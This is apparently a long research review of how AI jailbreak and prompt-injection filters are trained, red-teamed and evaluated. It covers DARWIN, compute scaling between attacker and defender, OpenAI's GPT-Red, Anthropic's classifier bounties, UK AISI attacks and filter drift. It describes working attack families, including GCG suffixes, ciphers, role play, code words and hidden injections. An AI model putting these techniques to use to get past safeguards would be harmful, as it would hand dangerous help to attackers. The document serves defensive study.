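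The main test used 1,725 prompts that the generators had not written. Without a filter, 36.0% of them produced a harmful answer. The filter's initial version, trained on ordinary labelled data, cut this to 9.2%, and training against the generators cut it to 4.6%. About half of the test prompts were harmless, so the final rate among harmful prompts is about twice as high. Harm was measured with one classifier during training and a different one in the test, which makes it less likely that the filter only learned the quirks of the first classifier. Measured with a third classifier, the final rate was 5.3%.

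Pahwa and colleagues' filter also improved on requests from other collections. On 320 HarmBench requests, the attack success rate fell from 16.8% with the initial version to 7.2% with the final one. However, neither test excluded whole attack families from training, and the 1,725 prompts come from the same collection as the filter's initial training data. The results are therefore good evidence of how the filter handles new prompts, but provide little evidence of how it would handle new attack families.

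The researchers also tested the final generator against several filters. The table gives the share of its prompts that got past each filter and led the target model to answer harmfully.

| Filter | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| WildGuard, an existing filter from another team | 27.8% |
| Their filter, a quarter of the way through training | 38.2% |
| Their filter, halfway through training | 31.5% |
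| A filter trained against a generator that never changed | 18.6% |
| Their final filter | 9.3% |

Training against a generator that kept adapting halved the attack success rate compared with training against one that stayed the same. This agrees with DARWIN's result that attacks on the current filter are more useful for training than a fixed set. The final filter also still blocked most attacks from earlier versions of the generator, which succeeded 5.1% and 6.4% of the time.

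The 9.3% probably makes the filter look stronger than it is. The final filter and the final generator were trained together, so the filter had already seen attacks similar to these, while WildGuard had not. Some of the filter's advantage over WildGuard must come from that exposure. A generator trained from scratch against the finished filter would be a harder test.

Qi and colleagues used DARWIN's generator to attack models from two earlier projects by other teams, LSA and MAGIC, which had trained their models to refuse jailbreaks by pitting them against attack generators. With up to 60 tries per request, DARWIN's generator succeeded on 92% of requests against the LSA model and on 97% to 100% against three MAGIC models. The average number of tries ranged from about 3 to 21.

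These language models defended themselves without a separate filter, so the rates may not apply to filters. The results do show that a model can withstand many rounds against one automated attacker and then fail almost completely against another. DARWIN's filter has done better on unfamiliar attacks, but it was tested on fixed prompts that its own developers selected.

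## Whether more compute favours the attacker or the defender

Most of the experiments described so far gave the attack generator a fixed budget, such as DARWIN's 60 tries per request. But attackers and developers can both buy more computing power each year. If their budgets grow together, a filter that is good enough today may become easier or harder to beat.

### Measuring both budgets

In *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*, Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2025) measured how this balance changes. They turned language models into text classifiers, so their results are more relevant to filters than those of most chatbot studies. Their main models, the Pythia family, ranged from 7.6 million to 11.6 billion parameters. The tasks included recognising spam and picking the less harmful of two conversations.

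The main attack, GCG, appends ten tokens (words or pieces of words) to an input and improves them step by step. At each step it uses the gradient to find promising replacements, tests 128 of them and keeps the best. The result usually looks like gibberish. Running more steps takes more compute and makes the attack succeed more often.

In each round of adversarial training, the researchers attacked 200 training examples and added the results to a growing pool. They then trained the classifier on 1,000 examples, some from the pool and some unaltered. The training attack grew from 8 steps in the early rounds to 64 in the last. After five rounds, the attack success rate on several tasks fell from above 90% to below 20%, and further rounds brought it below 5% for models of every size. Accuracy on ordinary inputs usually stayed the same or improved.

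Without adversarial training, larger models were not reliably harder to attack. On film reviews, GCG succeeded nearly every time against the smallest Pythia model and less than 20% of the time against the largest. But on spam, it succeeded more often against a model with 6.7 billion parameters than against one with 124 million.

Extra compute helped the attacker smoothly, with or without adversarial training. A simple formula describes the trend:

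$$\frac{p}{1-p} \approx c\,A^{a}$$

Here $p$ is the attack success rate, $A$ is the compute used for the attack, and $c$ and $a$ are constants for a given classifier. If $a$ is 1, doubling the compute raises a 2% success rate to about 3.9%. Adversarial training makes the same attack less effective. On the spam task, training that used 0.001% of the compute used to build the model cut the success rate of one attack from 50% to under 10%. But an attacker could raise the rate again by using more compute.

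### What the slope means

To compare the two budgets, Howe and colleagues calculated how much compute an attacker needs for a 2% success rate after each amount of adversarial training. They plotted the results on logarithmic scales, on which every doubling covers the same distance. A straight line on such a plot means that

$$A = k\,D^{s}$$

where $D$ is the compute spent on adversarial training, $A$ is the compute the attacker needs, $s$ is the slope of the line and $k$ sets its height.

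At a slope of 1, a defender who doubles $D$ also doubles the compute an attacker needs for a 2% success rate. At a slope of 0.5, doubling $D$ multiplies the compute the attacker needs by only $2^{0.5}$, or about 1.4. If both sides double their compute, the attacker has about 1.4 times as much as a 2% success rate requires, and so succeeds more than 2% of the time. The defender has to quadruple $D$ to double the compute the attacker needs, and increase $D$ a hundredfold to raise it tenfold.

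The slope was below 1 for every model size the researchers studied, so the attacker had the advantage whenever both sides' compute grew at the same rate. But larger models shifted the line up and to the left, so attacks needed more compute for a given amount of defence. Suppose the slope is 0.5 and switching to a larger model triples $k$. The attacker then needs three times as much compute, even without extra adversarial training. A defender who kept the smaller model would need nine times as much adversarial training to get the same effect. If the shift continues, attacking a large enough model will eventually take more compute than defending it, though nobody has tested models of that size.

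Canale's *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (2026) reanalysed the same data, using a preregistered method, to estimate how much adversarial training a classifier needs before a 128-step GCG attack succeeds at most 10% of the time. Larger classifiers needed fewer rounds but more compute in total, because each round used more. On the spam task, the compute needed grew roughly as model size to the power 0.60, so a model ten times larger needed about four times as much. Building the larger model takes ten times as much compute, so the defence's compute fell as a share of the compute used to build the model, from about 0.3% for the smallest model to 0.03% for the largest.

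This supports the finding that larger models help the defender, but Canale held the attack at a fixed strength, whereas real attackers can also use more compute. The smaller models also trained for more rounds, against attacks that strengthened more slowly. As Canale points out, this probably inflated the smaller models' compute use and exaggerated the advantage of larger models.

The slope compares how fast the attacker's and the defender's compute grow, so an attack can still take a lot of compute when the slope is below 1. The two amounts also cover different work. The defender trains the whole classifier once, while the attacker in this experiment runs a new search on every input. An attacker who finds a reusable trick, like the text that got many unrelated programs past Cylance's antivirus, also has to do the work only once.

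Strengthening a filter by using a larger model is also expensive, because the operator has to run the filter on every exchange. A filter ten times larger costs about ten times as much to run, even when nobody is attacking it.

### When the attack changes

The slope describes a contest over one kind of attack. Howe and colleagues also tested classifiers on attacks that differed from those in training. The training attacks added tokens at the end of the input, while the test attacks inserted them 90% of the way through or at the beginning.

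Larger models kept most of their protection when the tokens appeared 90% of the way through the input. Smaller ones improved more slowly with training, and some stopped improving. When the tokens came at the beginning, training did not reliably protect models of any size. This last result comes from only one run per model, since the test took a lot of compute, but it is striking because the attacker found the tokens by the same method and only changed their position. In these tests, each doubling of defence compute also increased the compute the attacker needed by less than it did against the familiar attack.

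The results fit claim (a), that training protects much less against new attack families, though a larger model can extend the protection to close relatives of the training attack. They also show that close relatives are hard to identify in advance. A person would probably not have guessed that moving the tokens from the end to near the end would matter much less than moving them to the start.

The quality of the training attacks mattered too. Training on GCG attacks protected classifiers of all sizes against BEAST, a weaker attack that does not use gradients. Training on random tokens gave much less protection against GCG. Canale found that no classifier of any size trained this way got GCG's success rate down to 10%, and the lowest rates were between 15% and 35%.

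Attackers can also avoid searches that need a lot of compute. *Risk Under Pressure* (Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues, 2026) measured how much compute an attacker needs to succeed on half of a set of harmful requests to chat models without a separate filter. A GCG search needed 20 times as much compute against a model with 7 billion parameters as against one with 0.5 billion, though much of the increase came from running a larger model at every step. Ready-made disguises, such as role play or a simple encoding, needed only 2.8 times as much. With ten tries per request, those disguises still succeeded on 94% of requests to the larger model, compared with 99% for the smaller one.

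Real attackers may prefer simple tricks to gradient attacks, as the phishing evidence suggested. A developer who measures only the compute needed for gradient attacks could therefore conclude that a larger model is much safer, even though the attacks that need the least compute work almost as well as before.

Using more compute on defence can even make some attacks easier. Ehghaghi and colleagues compared Qwen3-4B with a version given extra safety training on adversarial prompts in ordinary language. The extra training reduced the success rate of an attack that rewrites prompts in ordinary language from 98% to 75%, but GCG's success rate rose from 36% to 67%. The researchers attribute this to the mismatch between the fluent training prompts and the strings that GCG produces.

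GCG needs access to the target's internals, so someone attacking a private filter would have to develop the attack on a substitute model. Ehghaghi and colleagues developed attacks on a small open model and used them on a larger one from a later generation. The attacks succeeded on 15% of requests. The success rate rose quickly over the first few steps and then levelled off, so extra compute spent on the substitute soon stopped helping. Keeping a filter private may therefore deny attackers the steady gains that Howe and colleagues measured for attackers with full access.

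A defender can also use more compute each time the model answers, by letting it reason for longer. *Get RICH or Die Scaling* (2025) tested this on models that read both images and text, and found that the extra compute helped most when adversarial training had already made a model robust. The paper suggests this is because extra compute helps more when the parts of an attacked input resemble the training data. If so, the defender, who most needs help against new attack families, would benefit least from extra compute when facing them.

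### An attacker trained on a commercial scale

The classifiers in these studies are small by commercial standards. OpenAI has since put far more compute into the same kind of contest. In *GPT-Red*, Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2026) describe an automated attacker that the company trained with about as much compute as it uses for the reinforcement-learning stage of its recent GPT-5 models. They call this the largest published safety training run of its kind.

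GPT-Red is the best available test of what a very large budget can do for a defender, but it is only indirect evidence about filters. It hardens the language model itself rather than a separate filter, and it deals mainly with prompt injection, not jailbreaks. In an indirect injection, the attacker hides instructions in material such as a web page, email or file, hoping the model will obey them instead of its user. In a direct injection, the attacker types instructions that contradict those of the company running the service.

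OpenAI trained GPT-Red by self-play, in which an attacker and its opponents improve together. In each practice task, GPT-Red receives a goal, such as getting the defending model to leak private data. It may change only material that a real attacker could plausibly control. It can try attacks on the defending model and revise them based on the results before submitting a final version. Automatic checks reject attacks that break the rules.

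GPT-Red earns a reward if its final attack works. The defending model earns a reward for resisting the attack and completing its original task, so it cannot earn its reward by ignoring all outside material. The task requirement serves much the same purpose as the disguised harmless prompts in DARWIN's training.

In early runs with a single defending model, the attacker often settled on a narrow set of tricks. The researchers therefore trained it against many models with different weaknesses. They also found that self-play produced more robust defenders than training against fixed attackers. The filter experiments in *Peer Pressure* and DARWIN had shown the same advantage on a much smaller scale.

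OpenAI's announcement, *GPT‑Red* (2026), compares its trained attacker, GPT-Red, with human contestants on scenarios from a 2025 public contest, with the older GPT-5.1 as the target. GPT-Red found a successful attack in 84% of the scenarios, compared with 13% for the humans. OpenAI then used GPT-Red's attacks to train GPT-5.6, its latest model at the time.

### How well GPT-5.6 resisted

Wallace and colleagues tested GPT-5.6 on several kinds of indirect injection that they had kept out of its training.

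| Test | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| GPT-Red attacking GPT-5.6 in the contest scenarios | below 4% |
| Held-out attacks, datasets and domains | about 11% to 50% |
| Attacks that people wrote for the 2025 contest | 0% |

In the first test, GPT-Red could query GPT-5.6 and adapt its attacks, so the low rate is more impressive than a similar score on fixed prompts would be. Each GPT model up to GPT-5.6 did better in this test than the one before it.

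The second row combines several tests. The researchers ranked some of GPT-Red's attacks by success rate, trained GPT-5.6 on the weaker half and tested it on the stronger half. They also held out one dataset from each domain, such as web search, and the whole domain of agentic coding, in which a model works on software with powerful tools. GPT-5.6 resisted between 50% and 89% of the attacks. Some of the failures may be grading errors, since the researchers say that noise in some tests prevents any model from scoring 100%. DARWIN's filter stopped 74% of its held-out attacks, which is within the same range, but the two tests are too different for a close comparison.

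The contest attacks are the easiest of the three tests. People wrote them for older models and could not adapt them to GPT-5.6. The automatic grader counted one attack as a success, but a person checked it and found that it had failed.

Training against a weakness was very effective once GPT-Red had discovered it. GPT-5.1 resisted 5.2% of attacks from one family that an early version of GPT-Red had found, while GPT-5.6 resisted 95.9%. According to the announcement, the training did not reduce the model's ordinary capabilities or make it more likely to refuse legitimate requests.

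Even a low success rate can be enough for a persistent attacker. The Decoder, a technology news site, reports a success rate of about 3.8% for the stronger injections. At that rate, 20 independent attempts would give the attacker a 54% chance of at least one success, and 100 would give a 98% chance. Someone who hides instructions on a popular web page gets a new attempt whenever an AI agent reads it. But the exercise left out the other safeguards that OpenAI places around the model, so a real attacker should succeed less often.

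### The hope of a self-improving defence

OpenAI describes its method as a "flywheel" for safety. A more robust model gives the next version of GPT-Red harder practice, and a stronger GPT-Red produces better training attacks for the next model. If this continues, the defender would benefit from every improvement in AI, including those that also help attackers. The steady gains from one GPT model to the next are encouraging, but they do not give a slope like the one Howe and colleagues measured, because each model differed from its predecessor in many ways besides the amount of adversarial training. OpenAI also did not report how much compute an attacker would need to keep up.

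OpenAI reports that GPT-5.6 fails on only 0.05% of GPT-Red's direct injections. One reason for caution is that OpenAI used GPT-Red both to train GPT-5.6 and to run much of the testing. A harder test, like the one AutoRobust's detector faced, would be to train a new GPT-Red from scratch against GPT-5.6 and measure how often it succeeds. DARWIN's generator beat models that other teams had hardened with their own attackers, so a model that resists the attacker it trained against may still fail against a new one.

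GPT-Red may also miss whole kinds of attack. Wallace and colleagues caution that beating human contestants does not make it better than people in general, who may find scenarios or classes of attack that it missed. It had less practice with images, multi-turn conversations and jailbreaks. SiliconANGLE (2026), another technology news site, also describes it as weak at attacks that unfold over several exchanges. These gaps matter for filters because their main job is to stop jailbreaks.

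In its safety documentation for GPT-5.6, OpenAI says it spent more than 700,000 GPU hours on a separate automated search for universal jailbreaks, meaning single jailbreaks that work for most harmful requests in a domain. That is equivalent to running about 80 GPUs, the specialised chips used for AI, for a year. OpenAI also says it will keep searching automatically after release, so it evidently does not expect to find every weakness beforehand.

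OpenAI says that larger self-play runs kept finding new threats that could break existing models, though further training then reduced them. This helps a defender who finds the attacks first, but it also suggests that an attacker with a similar budget could find some that the defender has missed.

Little later evidence comes from outside OpenAI. *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* (Cross, 2026) reports that a newer model resisted 99.99% of direct injections and 97.13% of indirect ones, but these are again OpenAI's own figures. PromptArmor's *FrontierBreach*, an outside test that places attacks in realistic office work such as analysing a bond portfolio, reports successful attacks on leading models from every provider. PromptArmor is a security company with a commercial interest in finding weaknesses, but it bases its attacks on methods seen in real incidents, so its test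 does not depend on what GPT-Red learned.

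## Red-teaming of filters before release

OpenAI used a program for most of its attacks on its own model, while Anthropic has relied more on people. Anthropic has paid outsiders to attack successive versions of the filters that keep Claude from helping with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and it has published how often they succeeded. These records are a direct test of whether a developer can find attacks before anyone else does.

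### Training filters from written rules

Anthropic named its first system Constitutional Classifiers after its "constitution", a list of plain-English rules about what to permit and what to block. The rules on chemical weapons, for example, permit explanations of high-school chemistry but forbid advice on purifying restricted chemicals.

In *Constitutional Classifiers*, the researchers turned these rules into training data. A language model without safety training wrote questions for every category, then wrote harmful and harmless answers. Software translated and paraphrased these examples and rewrote some in the style of known jailbreaks, sometimes combining several changes. The researchers also gave a language model descriptions of known jailbreak techniques and had it write new attacks, some spread over several messages.

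They trained a prompt filter and a reply filter on this data. The reply filter estimated after every token whether the complete reply would be harmful. Larger filters, more training examples and more kinds of rewording generally made the system harder to bypass.

The researchers tested the filters on 5,681 held-out jailbreak attempts that used techniques and rewordings absent from the training data. With the filters in place, Claude refused more than 95% of these attempts. DARWIN's filter did much worse on its held-out attacks, letting 26% through, but it had to recognise many kinds of harmful request, whereas Anthropic's filters had to recognise one subject, and all the attempts on them concerned the same ten questions about chemical weapons. The prompts in both tests were fixed, so no attacker could react to a failure.

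### Two months of paid attacks

Anthropic had already tested an earlier prototype against human attackers. It recruited them through HackerOne, a company that runs bug bounties, which pay outsiders for reporting security flaws. About 800 people applied, Anthropic invited 405, and an estimated 183 actively participated over two months. Each tried to find a universal jailbreak, which here meant getting Claude to answer all ten dangerous questions on a list. The reward was up to $15,000.

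A language model graded each answer against a list of key facts drawn from an unguarded model's answers. An answer passed if it earned at least half the unguarded model's score. From usage logs, the researchers estimated that the testers spent 4,720 hours, with a 90% confidence interval of 3,242 to 7,417 hours, so Anthropic's headline figure of "over 3,000 hours" is conservative.

The testers submitted 113 reports. None passed on all ten questions, and nine passed on more than six. When the researchers required as much detail as an unguarded model gives, no report passed on more than five.

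One report at first seemed to show a completely successful attack. The reply filter had raised an alarm, but a programming error let up to 128 more tokens reach the user afterward. A real attacker could have exploited this error.

The filters stopped nearly all the attacks that Claude would otherwise have answered. On a sample of the testers' prompts, an unguarded model gave a passing answer about 16% of the time. Safety training alone reduced this only to 14%, while adding the prompt filter reduced it to 2% and adding both filters to 0.5%. The five monitors discussed earlier, by contrast, were best at catching what the model already refused.

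The prototype refused about 44% of the traffic on Anthropic's chat service, far too much for a product. An improved version covering the same subjects wrongly refused 1.74% and also stopped more of the sampled attacks. But the testers had designed those attacks for the prototype, so the comparison is weak evidence of how the improved version would perform against people trying to beat it.

The result also depends heavily on the requirement that one method work for every question. At least four reports passed on even the hardest question, and more than 30 passed on the easiest. A group that shared its methods could therefore have obtained passing answers to all ten. The researchers think many of those answers deserved lower scores. Some testers had collected points with very long replies, and others had reworded the questions until they looked harmless.

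The researchers focus on universal jailbreaks because making a weapon takes many steps, and a novice would need reliable help with nearly all of them. They illustrate this with a simple model in which an attacker has a 60% chance of getting a detailed answer at each step. Over ten steps, the chance of getting a detailed answer every time is $0.6^{10}$, or about 0.6%. The model assumes the steps are independent and leaves out attackers who retry a failed step or find the answer elsewhere.

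### The public challenge

From February 3 to 10, 2025, Anthropic invited the public to attack a version of Claude whose filters covered chemical weapons. Participants had to get answers to eight questions, one per level. Anthropic counted 339 participants, more than 300,000 chats and about 3,700 hours of effort.

Nobody cleared all eight levels in the first five days. Four entrants cleared them in the last two days, one of them a two-person team with a universal jailbreak. A second entrant's method was borderline universal, because it needed changes for some questions and parts of the answer to the last one. The other two methods did not meet the contest's definition of universal. Anthropic paid the four entrants a total of $55,000.

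The most successful methods were ciphers, role play, harmless code words for dangerous chemicals, and prompt injection, all of which were well known. Ciphers worked even though Anthropic had trained its prompt filter to block attempts to set up a coded conversation. The worst failures in the malware experiments had also come from new versions of familiar tricks, so claim (a), which emphasizes new attack families, describes only part of the problem.

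The challenge was easier than a real attack in two ways. An automatic grader told participants at once whether an answer was good enough, whereas a real attacker would have to follow the instructions to find out. Anthropic also left the filters unchanged all week and did not act against accounts that kept triggering them. But a determined group of attackers could spend far longer than a week and far more than the prize money.

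### How the finds changed the filters

Anthropic built the exchange classifier to counter the scattered questions and code words that had turned up in later testing. Cunningham and colleagues ran the existing prompt filter repeatedly on the whole conversation as the reply grew, which required no new kind of training. This took about 50% more compute than the earlier pair of filters.

To reduce the cost, they split the work into two stages. A small classifier screened every exchange and passed about 10% of them to a larger one. An alarm at the first stage only triggered a closer check, so the small classifier could raise many false alarms without blocking honest users. The two-stage design, newer models and more efficient software together cut the cost by a factor of 5.4.

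The final design replaces the small classifier with a probe, which computes a weighted sum of the guarded model's internal activations at each token, using learned weights. A high sum indicates harm. During training, the researchers averaged this sum over 16 tokens so that one odd word would not trigger an alarm. They also gave most weight to the points where the probe was most confident of harm, so that it would not learn to flag the harmless openings that harmful replies often have.

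The probe sends about 5.5% of traffic to a larger classifier. The system then combines the two scores:

$$z = 0.55\,z_{\text{probe}} + 0.45\,z_{\text{classifier}}$$

Each $z$ is a logit, a way of writing a probability so that 0 means 50%, positive numbers mean above 50% and negative numbers mean below 50%. Suppose the probe gives 2 (an 88% chance of harm) and the classifier gives −1 (27%). The combined score is 0.65 (about 66%), and the system blocks the exchange if this score exceeds its threshold.

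Combining the probe with the classifier helps because they make different mistakes. The researchers compared them on about 7,000 exchanges from testers whose work was not used in training. The probe's and classifier's scores agreed less than those of two separate classifiers, and the combination stopped more attacks than either alone. Anthropic also argues that attackers will find it much harder to manipulate a model's activations than its replies.

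### Four designs compared

Anthropic ran a bounty on each design, with eight questions instead of ten. The researchers counted an attack as a serious weakness if it succeeded on more than five of the eight, again by the half-detail standard. The table also shows how much extra computation each design needs, relative to a value of 100 for the first design.

| Design | Serious weaknesses | Attempts | Weaknesses per 1,000 attempts | Extra computing cost | Real traffic refused |
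|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate prompt and reply filters | 13 | 695,000 | 0.0187 | 100 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 2 | 226,000 | 0.0089 | 150 | 0.038% |
| Two stages | 5 | 569,000 | 0.0088 | 28 | 0.036% |
| Two stages with probe | 1 | 198,000 | 0.0051 | 3.5 | 0.050% |

From the first design to the last, the discovery rate fell by almost three quarters, and the computing required fell even more. Anthropic estimates that the final system uses roughly 1% of the computing needed to run Claude Opus 4.

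The counts are small, however. The first and last designs had 14 serious weaknesses between them, and the last design received 22% of the attempts on the two. If both were equally hard to beat, we would expect about three of the 14 in the last design, with a 15% chance of one or none. This comparison alone doesn't prove that the designs improved, but the downward trend across all four makes real improvement more likely.

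Conditions also changed between bounties. For the last two designs, Anthropic gave testers sample questions with the grading lists, raised the top reward to $35,000 and paid relatively more for universal attacks. These changes should have helped the attackers, which makes the lower rates more impressive. But Anthropic also replaced four of the eight questions, and the filters guarded different versions of Claude.

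Anthropic measured the 0.05% refusal rate in December 2025 by running the final system in the background on real Claude Sonnet 4.5 conversations. Most of the drop from the first paper's 0.38%, the figure it is often compared with, came before the redesign. After Anthropic retuned the first design, its refusal rate was only 0.073%, as the table shows. The final system refuses slightly more than the two designs before it.

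### What a null result proves

Testers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the final design, and nobody found a universal jailbreak. No attack got even half of an unguarded model's detail on all eight questions. This puts only a loose upper limit on how common such jailbreaks can be.

Suppose testers find universal jailbreaks independently and at a constant rate of $r$ per hour. The chance of finding none in $T$ hours is

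$$P(\text{none}) = e^{-rT}$$

By the usual statistical convention, a rate is too high to fit the result if it would produce no finds less than 5% of the time. Setting $e^{-rT}$ to 0.05 gives $rT \approx 3$. With $T$ at about 1,700 hours,

$$r \approx \frac{3}{1{,}700} \approx 0.0018 \text{ per hour}$$

The null result is therefore compatible with any rate from zero to about 0.0018 finds an hour. If 1,000 people each spent 100 hours attacking the filter after release, they would make about 176 finds at the upper rate. One might be enough if the finder shared it. To bring the limit down to one find per 100,000 hours, Anthropic would need about 300,000 hours of testing without a success.

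The public challenge produced one universal jailbreak in about 3,700 hours. At that rate, 1,700 hours of testing would find none about 63% of the time, so the null result could easily have occurred even if the new system were no better than the one that failed in public. The evidence for improvement therefore has to come from the falling rate of lesser weaknesses.

The formula also wrongly treats all hours as interchangeable. The only attack that passed on every question against the exchange classifier took 100 hours to develop, according to the person who found it. If a jailbreak takes one person 200 hours, a hundred people who each give up after 17 hours won't find it, even though they work 1,700 hours in total.

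### Attackers unlike the testers

The calculation applies to later attackers only if they resemble the testers in skill, tools and persistence. For the two-stage design, they did not. No jailbreak in the bounty got the guarded model to answer all the target questions at a level comparable to an unguarded model. But Cunningham and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that experts outside the bounty found universal jailbreaks for this design, using automated tools and considerable effort.

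Some of the most skilled testers work for governments. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* describes how testers from the American and British government institutes for AI security produced a universal jailbreak with an automated system, which Anthropic then used to improve the filters. The British institute, UK AISI, has beaten every system it has tested, though this has become harder. The time its testers needed to find a universal jailbreak rose about 40-fold between model generations, from minutes to several hours, according to the government announcement *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*.

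Davies, who leads the institute's red team, reports similar figures in *State of Jailbreaks*. The time needed to break some models rose from 10 minutes to 7 hours within six months, and Davies attributes this increase to developers' work on safeguards. More capable models were not much harder to break, and capability scores accounted for only about 10% of the variation in resistance. Breaking safeguards took about 5 hours for biological misuse and 10 minutes for other harmful content.

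These times are far shorter than the hours that bounty hunters spent without success. The systems and the standards for success differed, so the figures don't measure the gap in skill exactly, but an hour of an expert's time is clearly worth many hours of an average tester's. The team was still succeeding in 2026, when The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) reported that it took the team about six hours to get hacking tips from OpenAI's newest chatbot.

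Published defences have often failed against attackers who study them first. In *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), Nasr, Carlini and colleagues used adaptive attacks to beat most of twelve published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection. In February 2026, UK AISI's *Boundary Point Jailbreaking* reported that a fully automated attack had found universal jailbreaks for Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers and for OpenAI's prompt filter for GPT-5. Anthropic's classifiers had previously withstood thousands of hours of human testing.

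UK AISI told Anthropic and OpenAI about the attack before publishing it. Anthropic confirmed that the attack would have met its bounty's standard for a universal jailbreak, and said it knew of no earlier fully automated attack that had succeeded under comparable conditions. OpenAI said this was the first automated attack it knew of to beat its filter without starting from human-written attacks. Both companies developed defences against it.

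The attack required considerable expertise. UK AISI took months to develop it, and a researcher at a leading company needed several weeks to reproduce it, even with the institute's help. The institute also used accounts that the companies had agreed not to ban, whereas an ordinary account would probably have been closed after repeated alarms. The attack beat the filter guarding Claude Sonnet 4.5 in November 2025, the month before Anthropic tried the probe-based design on that model's traffic. It may therefore have beaten an earlier design, in which case it doesn't directly contradict the 1,736-hour result. But it does show that many hours of human testing are weak evidence of how a filter will perform against attackers with better tools.

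### Claude Fable 5

In June 2026, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 with filters that also covered cyberattacks. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, the American government, UK AISI, private organisations and its own staff had attacked the safeguards for thousands of hours in the weeks before release. None found a universal jailbreak for cyber tasks, though Anthropic expected that somebody eventually would.

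Anthropic released the model on June 9. By June 12, the American government had learned that researchers at Amazon had found a way around the filters. Their prompts led the model to point out several software flaws and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. The government imposed export controls, and Anthropic suspended the model for all users. Bove (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* that the model returned on July 1.

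Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) plays down the danger. In the company's tests, several weaker models found the same flaws, and all the models it tried could write the same code. The company says the reported bypass was narrow and reached only work that the filters block as a precaution. It then trained a new filter that stops the reported technique more than 99% of the time but also blocks harmless coding requests more often. At the end of June, Anthropic knew of no universal jailbreak for the model.

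If Anthropic is right about the danger, the testing before release did much of what it was supposed to do. Testers had looked hardest for universal jailbreaks, and neither they nor outsiders had found one. But a narrow bypass still came to light within three days, even though the filters were so strict that at launch they blocked almost all biology questions. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) explains that in August the company rewrote the biology rules to permit more harmless uses, generated new training data from them and retrained the filter. This cut biology requests diverted to a weaker model by about 85%. The original test results did not automatically apply to the more permissive filter, so Anthropic had to check again that it still caught dangerous requests.

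Other outside tests of Fable 5 suggest progress but don't show that the filters are secure. In *One Jailbreak Made Headlines. We Already Had 11*, Hall (2026) reports that 130 jailbreaks known to 0DIN worked on Claude Opus 4.7, 91 on Opus 4.8 and 11 on Fable 5. Hall works for 0DIN, a company that pays for reports of jailbreaks. The suspension cut the testing short, so 11 is a minimum. These were also old attacks, and vulnerability to new ones may have fallen much less.

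*Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) tested Fable 5 and Opus 4.8 with four families of automated attack on 7,826 harmful requests. The models resisted most of the attacks, and most of the successful ones were adaptive. This is consistent with the difference between the results of Anthropic's own fixed tests and those of its public challenge.

People also disagree about what counts as a jailbreak. SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak* covers a hacker's claim to have broken the model soon after its release, which Anthropic rejected. Anthropic has since worked with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others to draft a scale for rating jailbreaks. Ratings depend on how much a jailbreak adds to what existing tools can do, how many harmful tasks it works for, how much skill it takes to use and how easily others could find it. On such a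 scale, a universal jailbreak that anyone can copy would matter more than dozens of narrow ones, so the number of jailbreaks found, before or after release, is a poor measure of how well a filter protects.

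## How filters age and are retrained in use

Testing before release covers the attacks known at the time. Once a filter is in use, people write new attacks, and the operator can retrain the filter on those it missed. Few published records follow a filter through this process. The two most useful cover ten months of jailbreaks from 2023 and a few months of a commercial filter's use in 2026.

### Ten months of jailbreaks

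Piet and colleagues measured how quickly a jailbreak filter goes out of date, much as *TESSERACT* did for Android malware detectors. They compiled about 3,900 jailbreaks and 19,650 harmless queries dated between February and December 2023. The harmless queries came from WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations. Most of the jailbreaks came from JailbreakChat, a website where people posted and voted on jailbreaks.

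Nobody knows how often people used each jailbreak, so the researchers estimated this from the votes in 188 archived copies of the site. For each day they drew ten jailbreaks at random, favouring those whose vote counts were high or rising fast, and attached a harmful request to each. This gave about 3,000 prompts, built from only 76 jailbreaks. Another 900 jailbreaks came from an existing collection of forum posts, which they relabelled because many of its labels were wrong.

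Researchers trained a small language model as a filter on the first month of data and then left it unchanged. Over the next nine months, its false negative rate rose from 0.2% to 5.5%.

Malware detectors decline in the same way but much further. DREBIN missed about half of the malware that appeared in the two years after its training. However, the jailbreak data probably make the filter look more durable than it would be in use. The researchers included only single-message jailbreaks written by people, and assumed that attackers did not know about the filter, so the data contain no adaptive attacks. The jailbreaks and the harmless queries also came from different websites, so the filter may have learned partly to tell the websites apart. The prompts are also three years old and predate trained attackers such as GPT-Red.

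### Retraining a filter on its own verdicts

As with malware detectors, regular retraining slows the decline but normally needs people to label new examples. Piet and colleagues tried retraining without human labels. Each week, the current filter labeled the new prompts. The researchers added these to the training data, treating every label as correct, and trained the next week's filter on the enlarged set.

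At a false positive rate of 0.1%, the unchanged filter missed about 4% of jailbreaks over the whole period, and the one retrained on its own verdicts missed 0.3%. A filter retrained each week with correct labels for every prompt did no better than the one retrained on its own verdicts. Android malware detectors still missed many new malicious apps, even with fresh labels every month.

Retraining a filter on its own labels works only while attacks change gradually. Suppose a filter blocks every prompt that scores above 0.5. A slightly altered jailbreak might score 0.8, so the filter labels it harmful, and after retraining it scores 0.98. The retrained filter is then more likely to catch the next small alteration. But a new kind of jailbreak might score only 0.1, so the filter labels it harmless, and retraining lowers its score further.

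The method also needs enough labelled data at the start and frequent retraining. When the researchers labelled only the first week of data, the filter retrained weekly on its own verdicts missed 2.7% of jailbreaks at a false positive rate of 0.3%. It missed only 0.2% when it received correct labels. With monthly retraining on its own verdicts, it missed 4.4%, almost as many as a filter that was never retrained.

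Retraining the filter on only the half of the prompts it was least certain about made it slightly worse overall. In the malware result, by contrast, the apps the detector was least certain about were the most useful to label. The results probably differ because the malware labels came from outside the detector. A filter that labels its own training prompts is most likely to mislabel the ones it is least certain about.

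The data also contain many repeats. After one of the 76 jailbreaks enters the training data, later prompts often reuse it with a different request. The 0.3% figure was therefore measured mostly on jailbreaks already in the filter's training data. Near-copies made the Android detectors look better in the same way.

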